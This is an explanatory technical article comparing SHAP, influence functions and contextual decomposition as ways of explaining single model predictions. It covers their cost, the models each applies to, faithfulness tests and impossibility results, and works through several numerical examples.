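# SHAP, influence functions and contextual decomposition compared: cost, model scope and what each explanation tells a person

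## Three questions one can ask about a single prediction

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output, rather than how the model behaves in general. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to produce one. Three of the best known are SHAP, which grew out of game theory; influence functions, from statistics; and contextual decomposition, from language processing.

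A sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. Suppose it labels the phrase "not very good", a toy example from *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), as negative. Someone who asks why could be asking any of three questions. The first is which words mattered. "Good" looks positive, so perhaps "not" alone made the output negative. The second is which reviews in the training data led the model to this output. Perhaps hundreds contained "not very", or a handful had the wrong label. The third is how the words combined inside the network. In Singh and colleagues' illustration, "very" strengthens "good" into a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then reverses the whole phrase.

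SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, addresses the question of which words influenced the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among the players of a cooperative game. SHAP treats the words as the players and the model's output as the winnings, and it scores each word by its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the words could be added. It is a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) by its contribution to one output.

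Influence functions trace the output to training examples, a task known as training-data attribution. They come from robust statistics, where Cook and Weisberg described them around 1980. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They observed that earlier work explained predictions in terms of a fixed model and left open "where the model came from". An influence score estimates, without retraining the model, how its error on "not very good" would change if training had given one review slightly more weight.

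Contextual decomposition is the most recent of the three methods. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* to show how words combine in networks that process text, as well as which words matter. It splits the values inside the network into a share that comes from a chosen phrase and a share that involves anything else. Because it scores whole phrases, it can isolate an interaction, which is the effect of several words together beyond the sum of their separate effects. Suppose "not very good" scores −2.0 as a whole, "very good" scores +1.8 and "not" scores −0.6. The two parts add up to +1.2, so the interaction between them is −3.2 and accounts for most of the negative score.

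### Terms and model types

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose outcome depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to 1. If a sentiment classifier gives "not very good" a logit of 2.1 for negative and 0.4 for positive, the probability of negative is e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^0.4), or about 0.85. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. In this example, the loss is 0.17 if the correct label is negative and 1.87 if it is positive.

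A forward pass runs the model once on an input. A backward pass then works back through the same arithmetic to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss or a logit changes with each weight or input value. Training repeats both passes many times, adjusting the weights slightly after each round. Passes are also the natural unit for measuring how much compute an explanation takes.

Masking means replacing part of an input with a neutral stand-in to see what the model does without it. Most models cannot accept a sentence with a gap, so something has to fill it, and researchers disagree about what counts as neutral. Murdoch and colleagues describe one method that replaces a word's vector with zeros, and they used a row of full stops for another. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that the missing features take in the data.

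Four types of model matter for the comparison:

- A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, takes in text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Gates, which are values between 0 and 1, multiply the old memory and the new material and so determine how much of each survives. Contextual decomposition began with these multiplications, because they are where one word's effect comes to depend on another's.
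- A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and passes the results through layers that set negative values to zero or keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood. Singh and colleagues extended contextual decomposition to such layers.
- A transformer processes all the words of a text together. Its attention layers rebuild the representation of each word as a weighted mixture of the others, and today's large language models are of this type.
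- A decision-tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many small trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about columns in a table. Its output moves in jumps as an input crosses a threshold, so the gradients that neural networks supply are missing. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) is a typical application: an ensemble built with the XGBoost software predicted whether a photograph carried the label "Attractive" from 39 other labels, and a version of SHAP made for trees scored each label's contribution.

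### Faithfulness and how to test it

All of these methods return numbers, whether or not the numbers describe the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to bad outputs, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

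They conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation is correct would not need it. This counts against some of the evidence in the founding papers. Lundberg and Lee present closer agreement with human intuition as a merit of SHAP, and Jacovi and Goldberg list their paper among those that conflate the two properties. Murdoch and colleagues support contextual decomposition partly by showing that its phrase scores agree with the sentiment labels people gave the same phrases. Such agreement is some evidence of faithfulness when the network is accurate (theirs reached 87 percent), because an accurate network has presumably learned something close to the human labels. It is much weaker evidence for outputs the network gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained.

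Faithfulness also concerns only the model. The CelebA audit treats its SHAP scores as associations the classifier learned, not as evidence that the traits cause anyone to be attractive.

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so researchers check explanations indirectly. The most common check for feature attribution is the deletion test, in which researchers mask the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, measure how much the output changes, and compare the result with masking in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports such a test on 30 sales series. Masking by attributed importance changed the forecast far faster than random masking in all five repetitions, each with different background data.

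Conversely, one can keep only the top-ranked parts and check whether the output stays the same. The deletion measure is usually called comprehensiveness and the keeping measure sufficiency, and the two can disagree. Suppose a model classifies the review "dull and awful" as negative, and the explanation highlights only "dull". The model still outputs "negative" when given that word alone, so the explanation is sufficient. But it also outputs "negative" when "dull" is deleted, because "awful" remains, so the same explanation fails the deletion test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these tests can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find that the tests differ in what an explanation is taken to imply about the model,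 which altered inputs are compared, and how the results are combined. They argue that none of the eight is correct in general, and that the choice has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted parts. A good deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the replacement was.

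For training-data attribution, the counterpart of deleting words is to delete training examples and retrain the model. The change in output after removing one example is the leave-one-out effect, which influence scores are meant to approximate. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, removed many examples at once and retrained BERT, a transformer for text. When they removed the tenth of the training data with the most positive influence on a sentiment prediction, the model's confidence in that prediction fell by 6.0 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent when they removed a random tenth.

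Another kind of check uses a case where the tester already knows the right answer. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose a minimal version, in which a method that explains by linear formulas should recover the model when the model is a simple linear formula. Another version edits a text and checks whether the explanation points to the edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 100 pairs of texts, using SHAP to score features inside a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.52 at identifying the edited features when the edit removed something and 0.79 when it inserted something. The signal being explained moved in the right direction in 77 percent of the removals and 70 percent of the insertions, so a poorer signal cannot account for the near-failure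 on removals.

Jacovi and Goldberg would expect mixed results like these, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong for some inputs. It is therefore more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task and type of input than to call it faithful or unfaithful outright.

### Shared techniques, different targets

The three methods have separate literatures and vocabularies. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have more in common than this suggests. It distinguishes feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution, which assigns an output to internal parts of the network such as neurons or layers. It finds that all three kinds of attribution use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation.

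| Technique | Features of the input | Training examples | Components of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Mask words and rerun the model (occlusion, SHAP) | Drop examples and retrain (leave-one-out, Data Shapley) | Overwrite internal values during a run (causal tracing, Neuron Shapley) |
| Gradients | Sensitivity of the output to each word (Integrated Gradients) | Loss gradients for the explained input and each training example (influence functions) | Sensitivity of the output to each internal value (attribution patching) |
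| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to outputs on masked inputs (LIME) | Fit one to outputs of models trained on subsets of the data (Datamodels) | Fit one to outputs with components switched off (COAR) |

SHAP, Data Shapley and Neuron Shapley all use Shapley's rule to divide credit. SHAP divides it among words, Data Shapley among training examples, and Neuron Shapley among neurons.

Contextual decomposition does not fit neatly into one cell. Its original form scores words and phrases, which makes it a form of feature attribution, but it gets the scores by splitting values inside the network, without masking inputs or fitting a separate model. Later versions also score the network's components. The method is still related to Shapley values: at each non-linear step it averages over the orders in which contributions could arrive, and Murdoch and colleagues point out that this approximates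 them. Zhang and colleagues concede that their three techniques do not cover every method.

They also discuss the objection that the three research areas have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so, because each has its own purposes and natural comparisons. Methods that share a technique do have some problems in common. Whether the subsets consist of words or training examples, testing many of them takes a lot of computation, and random sampling makes scores vary from run to run. But the objection has some force for a person choosing a method, because knowing that two methods share a technique does not help them decide whether they need to know about words or about training data.

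In experiments on BERT, Han and colleagues compared influence scores with word scores, which they computed from gradients instead of SHAP. For sentiment, training examples that contained the highest-scoring word of the input also tended to have high influence. For natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern was the opposite. This does not look like a failure of the influence scores, which passed the retraining check on the inference task too. Removing the most positively influential tenth of the data cut confidence by 11.6 percent, while removing a random tenth left it almost unchanged. Han and colleagues favour the explanation that inference depends on relations between words, which scores for single words cannot express.

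The three methods address different questions, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. SHAP might single out "not", influence functions might return a set of training reviews, and contextual decomposition might show a large negative interaction between "not" and "very good". SHAP and contextual decomposition are the most directly comparable, since both can score a single word in units of the logit. But they treat the surrounding words differently, and a difference between their scores may reflect only that.

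Some newer methods are designed to address several of these questions together. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) breaks a prediction down by training example, model parameter and training step, with scores that sum to the output. It does not score the words of the input. DualXDA, another framework cited in that paper, combines training data with input features.

The main differences between the methods are how much computation they need and which models they work on. SHAP in its general form only requires the ability to run the model, though it may have to run it many times. Influence functions require the training data and the gradients. Contextual decomposition requires the network's internal values and a splitting rule for every type of layer. A team that rents a model through a company's interface may therefore be unable to compute which training data shaped an output, even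 if that is what it most wants to know.

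## Computing SHAP values for one prediction

Computing SHAP values takes four steps:

1. Choose the features to score. In a text they can be words, sentences or whole documents, in an image pixels or patches, and in a table the columns.
2. Choose what "absent" means, that is, what the model receives in place of a missing feature.
3. Run the model on versions of the input that keep some features and lack others, and record the output each time. For a classifier this is usually the logit of one class. For models that write text, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, record how probable the original answer remains.
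4. Combine the recorded outputs into one score per feature.

The second and third steps define the value function, v(S), which is the model's output when only the features in the subset S are present. M features have 2^M subsets, so the choice of features largely determines how much computation is needed. A 200-word review has about 10^60 subsets if each word is a feature, but only 1,024 if each of its ten sentences is a feature.

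### "Not very good" worked in full

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not very good" and its parts these made-up logits for the positive class.

| Words present | Positive logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −2 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −3 |

To find the Shapley values, add the words in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Take the order "good", "not", "very". "Good" moves the logit from 0 to 2, a contribution of +2. "Not" then moves it from 2 to −2, a contribution of −4, and "very" moves it from −2 to −3, a contribution of −1. Three words can arrive in six orders:

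| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| not, good, very | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| very, good, not | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −6 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −3.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 |

Every row sums to −3, the change from no words to the full phrase, so the averages do too. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

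φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that lack feature i. The bracket on the right is what feature i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. For "not", the fractions are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 each for "very" and "good", and 1/3 for "very good". The weighted sum is (−1)/3 + (−1)/6 + (−4)/6 + (−6)/3, or −3.17.

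"Good" scores 2 on its own, but its SHAP value here is only 0.33 because Shapley's rule splits each interaction equally among the words involved. "Not" and "good" together score −2, although their separate scores sum to +1, so their interaction is −3 and each word's share is −1.5. "Very" and "good" have an interaction of +1, so each word's share is +0.5. All three words together have a further interaction of −2, so each word's share is −0.67. The SHAP value for "good" is therefore 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.67, or 0.33.

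Someone who sees only the three final scores cannot recover these interactions. A weakly positive word would look the same as a strongly positive word that "not" has mostly cancelled. Kang and colleagues give a similar example, "Her acting never fails to impress". SHAP gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, but those scores don't show that the two words form a double negative.

### Why Shapley's formula

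Simpler methods score a word by its logit alone, which gives −1, 0 and 2 for the three words, or by the change when it is deleted from the full phrase, which gives −6, −1 and −2. The first set sums to +1 and the second to −9, but the phrase scores −3.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the scores plus the output for an empty input equal the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

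The scores are unique only for a given value function, so two people who follow the formula exactly can still get different scores if they fill in absent features differently. The properties also don't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of deleting a feature. In the example, "good" has a positive score, yet deleting it raises the positive logit from −3 to −1.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs every subset, which becomes impractical beyond about twenty features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose procedure that Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains the same scores from a regression, and a regression can work from a sample of subsets. Each data point is one masked input. Its predictors are M ones and zeros that record which features are present, and its target is the model's output. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to these points and uses the coefficients as scores. A subset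 with s features present has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. This weighting rule is the "kernel" in the name. For the empty and the full input the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the fit to match the model exactly at those two points. In between, nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. With ten features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014.

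In the three-word example, all six intermediate subsets have the same weight, 1/3, so the regression can be solved by hand. The empty input fixes the starting value at 0, and the full phrase fixes the sum of the scores at −3. "Not" alone has a logit of −1, which gives a first estimate of −1 for its score. "Very good" has a logit of 3, so "not" would have to score −6 to bring the total to −3, which gives a second estimate. The average of the two is −3.5. The same method gives −0.5 for "very" (from 0 and −1) and 0 for "good" (from 2 and −2). These averages sum to −4, so adding 1/3 to each brings the total to −3. The results are −3.17, −0.17 and 0.33, the same Shapley values as before.

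With more features, KernelSHAP samples the subsets, so its scores are estimates. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled subsets and 100 background rows for tables with roughly ten columns. Repeating a run with a different random seed shows how much the scores depend on the sample. TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP replace the sampling with faster calculations for particular kinds of model.

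### What to put in place of absent features

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common value functions:

- A single reference replaces every absent feature with a fixed value, such as zero, a black pixel or a mask token. It needs only one model run per subset, but the scores depend on the reference, and a text full of mask tokens may resemble nothing in the training data.
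- Independent sampling, also called marginal or interventional, fills in absent features from background data without regard to the features that are present, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional sampling, also called observational, fills them in only with values that occur together with the features that are present.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional sampling and then treat the features as independent to make the calculation manageable. Independent sampling remains more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from.

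The last two agree in general only when the features are independent of each other. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's annual income and ignores a second column for monthly income. It outputs 1 when annual income is high and 0 when it is low. Half of the applicants have high values in both columns, and the other half have low values in both. The average output is 0.5, so the scores for a high-income applicant must add up to 0.5, the difference between that applicant's output and the average.

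| Columns present | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| annual income | 1 | 1 |
| monthly income | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Score for annual income | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score for monthly income | 0 | 0.25 |

Under conditional sampling, a high monthly income implies a high annual income, so a column the model never uses receives half the credit. Both sets of scores are correct Shapley values. Independent sampling shows an engineer which columns the model uses, while conditional sampling shows which columns carry information about the output. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the general point that when one feature is derived from another, exact Shapley scores depend on how absent features are filled in.

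Independent sampling runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a high annual income with a low monthly one. Training does little to determine the outputs there, but they still affect the scores and can make them misleading. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The output on the ring clearly varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP score is exactly 0 at every data point. They chose the outputs off the ring so that the contributions to that score cancel.

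They also propose that people who want to drop features with small average scores first shuffle each column of the data separately, so that the rows include the unusual combinations, and then compute SHAP. If a feature's average absolute score is small on the shuffled rows, removing it changes the model's output little. This guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, even where it approximates the true Shapley values poorly. But the guarantee concerns a feature's role over the whole shuffled dataset, so it does not make the explanation of a single row safer to rely on.

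The background data also set the point of comparison. For a linear model with independent sampling, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data. If a loan score rises by 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, an applicant who earns $30,000 where the average is $50,000 gets a SHAP value of −40 for income. The negative value means only that the applicant's income is below average, and more income would still raise the loan score.

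### Recovering interactions in long texts

A method can score interactions between words directly instead of dividing them among single words. This is difficult because 100 words contain 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

The model's output on masked inputs can be written as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term adds its coefficient if the mask removes an even number of the words in its set, and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. With all 2^M terms, where M is the number of words, the sum can represent any value function exactly. In practice, most coefficients are close to zero, and the large ones usually involve fewer than five words.

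SPEX uses masks designed to find the large coefficients. In the main experiments, each of three batches of masks merges the coefficients into 256 groups, so the model's outputs give only each group's total. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one. SPEX then runs altered versions of the masks, which flip that coefficient's sign in a pattern specific to its set of words. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so a decoder can identify the set even when smaller coefficients add noise. SPEX subtracts each identified term from the other groups that contain it and repeats the search. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask.

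Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about stretching. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent, which supports that part of the explanation.

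The drawback is the number of model calls, which *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts at about 20,000 for an input with 100 features. The original SPEX experiments used 31,488 calls for inputs of that length in their main setting and 7,872 in a smaller one.

ProxySPEX produces explanations as faithful as SPEX's with about a tenth of the model calls because it also uses the fact that when a set of words interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Butler and colleagues checked this pattern on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and 20 from an image-captioning task. They removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions and checked whether the remaining set was also among the strongest. On average, this was true more than 80 percent of the time.

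Decision trees are well suited to this structure because they build combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the input, records the model's outputs, and trains an ensemble of boosted trees to predict those outputs from the masks. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then extracts the ensemble's Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. In the two tasks examined, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full ensemble. An optional last step re-estimates these coefficients by regression on the recorded outputs.

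With about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls for 100 features, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs roughly 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX kept improving with more calls after LASSO had stopped.

SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and can fail when many do. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did worse when a group of inputs interacted strongly but smaller groups within it did not. Long lists of interactions are harder to read than one score per word, but a closed formula converts either method's coefficients into Shapley values, so a reader can have both.

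### Whether reconstruction is a fair test of SHAP

Kang and colleagues also tested how well each method's scores predict the model's output on 10,000 random masks of each film review. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average output, and negative for anything worse than that. The additive method in this table uses Banzhaf values, which come from a linear regression that weights all subsets equally.

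| Words in the review | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

On two question-answering datasets, SHAP's scores ranged from −5.29 to 0.23 with no steady trend. Butler and colleagues cite the negative scores when explaining why they compare ProxySPEX with LASSO rather than SHAP.

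Kang and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to sum to the output for the full input, not to predict other outputs. In the three-word example, the SHAP scores reach an R² of 0.21 when used to predict the outputs for all eight subsets. The best additive fit starts at 1 and gives −3 to "not", 0 to "very" and 0.5 to "good". Its R² is 0.67, but it predicts −1.5 for the full phrase, the input being explained, where the model's output is −3.

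Long inputs make the difference larger. A random mask on 1,000 words nearly always keeps between 450 and 550 of them, and KernelSHAP gives such subsets very little weight. Its fit has to match the model's outputs for the empty and the full input, so for half-masked texts it predicts values near the midpoint of those two outputs. If the real outputs are consistently above or below that midpoint, every prediction is off by a similar amount. If the real outputs also differ little from each other, even a moderate error of this size pushes R² far below 0, though it would leave the ranking of the words unchanged. This probably explains part of the −17.31, and sampling error across more than a thousand scores may explain some of the rest.

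In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han and colleagues treat KernelSHAP and seven other methods as simple approximations of a model, each fitted to its own neighbourhood of altered inputs. They prove that when the simple form cannot reproduce the model, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit some other neighbourhood badly. This theorem applies to the reconstruction test, which uses the uniformly random masks that Banzhaf values, unlike SHAP values, are fitted to.

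The test is therefore a poor check on whether SHAP values are correct, but it does fairly measure how well they predict what the model would do with other words missing. They predicted this poorly on long reviews. Even the Banzhaf fit levelled off near 0.6 on those reviews, so some of the shortfall comes from ignoring interactions, and no set of additive scores could remove it. SPEX also beat the additive methods on long inputs in a deletion test, which is closer to how people use SHAP rankings.

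### Impossibility theorems and replies to them

People also use SHAP to judge the effect of a small change in a feature, for example whether a higher income would improve a loan decision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP scores alone can be no better than guessing for such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference to the input.

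Suppose a user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls with income near a given applicant, and applies a rule that uses only the SHAP score. Consider the rule's lowest chance of being right across models whose output rises, and its lowest chance across models whose output falls. The theorem shows that these two chances add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip gives.

The result needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the background data lies outside a small range around it. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

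A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Its SHAP score is the output at the input minus the average output. Suppose the background data are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the input is 0.1, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.2 in either direction. The range from −0.1 to 0.3 holds a fifth of the data. If the model outputs 0 throughout that range and averages −1.25 elsewhere, its overall average is −1 and the SHAP score is 1. A model that rises or falls in a straight line through 0 at the input also averages 0 over the range, so its score is also 1 if its outputs elsewhere are the same. The score can't distinguish the flat, rising and falling models because it depends on outputs far from the input.

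The theorem limits what scores with both completeness and linearity can reveal about a model's behaviour near an input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) loosely describes it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs in trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, picked 20 test examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting the direction of change and at identifying features to which the model was sensitive. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model near the input, sometimes did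 much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance. The networks were small by current standards, but the results suggest that the problem is not limited to contrived models.

A stronger objection is that these tests use SHAP for something it does not measure. The applicant's income score of −40 correctly explains how a below-average income lowered the result, but it would be a mistake to read the minus sign as advice to earn less. The theorem rules out only inferences about nearby changes, so the comparison with the background is still valid. The theorem also requires features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. The positive score for "good" shows that scores for such words can be misread in the same way.

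Knowing more about the model can also make SHAP values more informative. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that SHAP with independent sampling is never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input, and a deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample of other inputs without changing the scores. SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the depth, because a tree with few leaves can't fit every such pattern. This is a weak standard, since ruling out a single pattern is enough. They also show that when two features always have equal values, SHAP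 can be uninformative even for functions as simple as constant values on a grid.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to rankings of features by overall importance. If two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models trained with different random seeds can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, and a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. They found this instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order remains uncertain. They also point out that the theorem does not imply an error in any one model's SHAP values. A bank that must explain a decision made by its model can still do so, but it should not present the order of two correlated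 features as a fact about lending.

To find out how small input changes affect the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on the changed inputs. If a limit on how fast the output can change is known, the number of runs needed to detect an effect of a given size can be calculated. In their example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an output change of more than 1 percent with over 90 percent probability and no false alarms. The required number of runs grows exponentially with how many features change together. For one column, such as a loan applicant's income, a few dozen runs at different values would usually show the direction of the effect.

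## Estimating the influence of training examples

Ranking 50,000 reviews by their leave-one-out effects on one prediction would take 50,000 training runs, each omitting one review. Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation on the trained model. The calculation is exact for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, and people use it to estimate the effect of removing the example.

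### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ (another word for a network's weights) that minimise the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Let θ̂ be the minimum. Koh and Liang derive the influence of a training example z on a test example as follows:

1. Let z count slightly more. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the minimum moves from θ̂ to a nearby point θ_ε. Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as deleting it.
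2. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. The minimum therefore moves at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Multiply by the gradient of the test loss to see how fast that loss changes:

influence of z = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

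Multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the predicted change in test loss if the model were trained without z. The gradient of the loss on z measures how that loss still varies with the parameters at the end of training. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving far in those directions would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. The test gradient converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. Any other differentiable output, such as a logit, can replace the test loss.

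In Koh and Liang's convention, a positive score marks a harmful example, because giving that example more weight raises the test loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) and *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) drop the minus sign, so a positive score marks a helpful example. Both conventions appear in software and papers, and a reader who confuses them will mistake the most helpful training examples for the most harmful.

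The derivation assumes the loss is twice differentiable, θ̂ is a true minimum, and H is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. If it curves downward in some direction, the formula predicts that the parameters move the wrong way along it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks usually do not.

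### A regression with three points

A simple example is the one-parameter model y = θx with training points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). With half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is θ = Σxy / Σx² = 15/6 = 2.5. The second derivative of each point's loss is x², so the average Hessian is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Each point's gradient is (θx − y)x, and the three gradients sum to zero because the best fit minimizes the total loss.

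Removing a training point should move θ by that point's gradient divided by nH, where nH = 6. Suppose the test point is (1, 3). Its loss is 0.125 and its gradient is −0.5, so the predicted change in test loss is −0.5 times the predicted shift in θ.

| Point removed | Gradient | Predicted shift in θ | Actual shift in θ | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
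| (1, 1) | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.30 | −0.125 | −0.105 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | +0.08 | +0.10 | −0.042 | −0.045 |
| (2, 6) | −2 | −0.33 | −1.00 | +0.167 | +1.000 |

The predicted effects have the right signs and the right order, but the actual effect of (2, 6) on the test loss is six times the prediction.

Most of the error arises because the influence function keeps the Hessian, the curvature of the loss, fixed. If (2, 6) receives extra weight ε, the minimum lies at θ = (5 + 12ε)/(2 + 4ε). The slope of this curve at ε = 0 is 1, so a straight line predicts that removing the point (ε = −1/3) shifts θ by −0.33. But removing the point also reduces the curvature, which is the denominator, from 2 to 2/3. With a third of the curvature left, θ moves three times as far as predicted.

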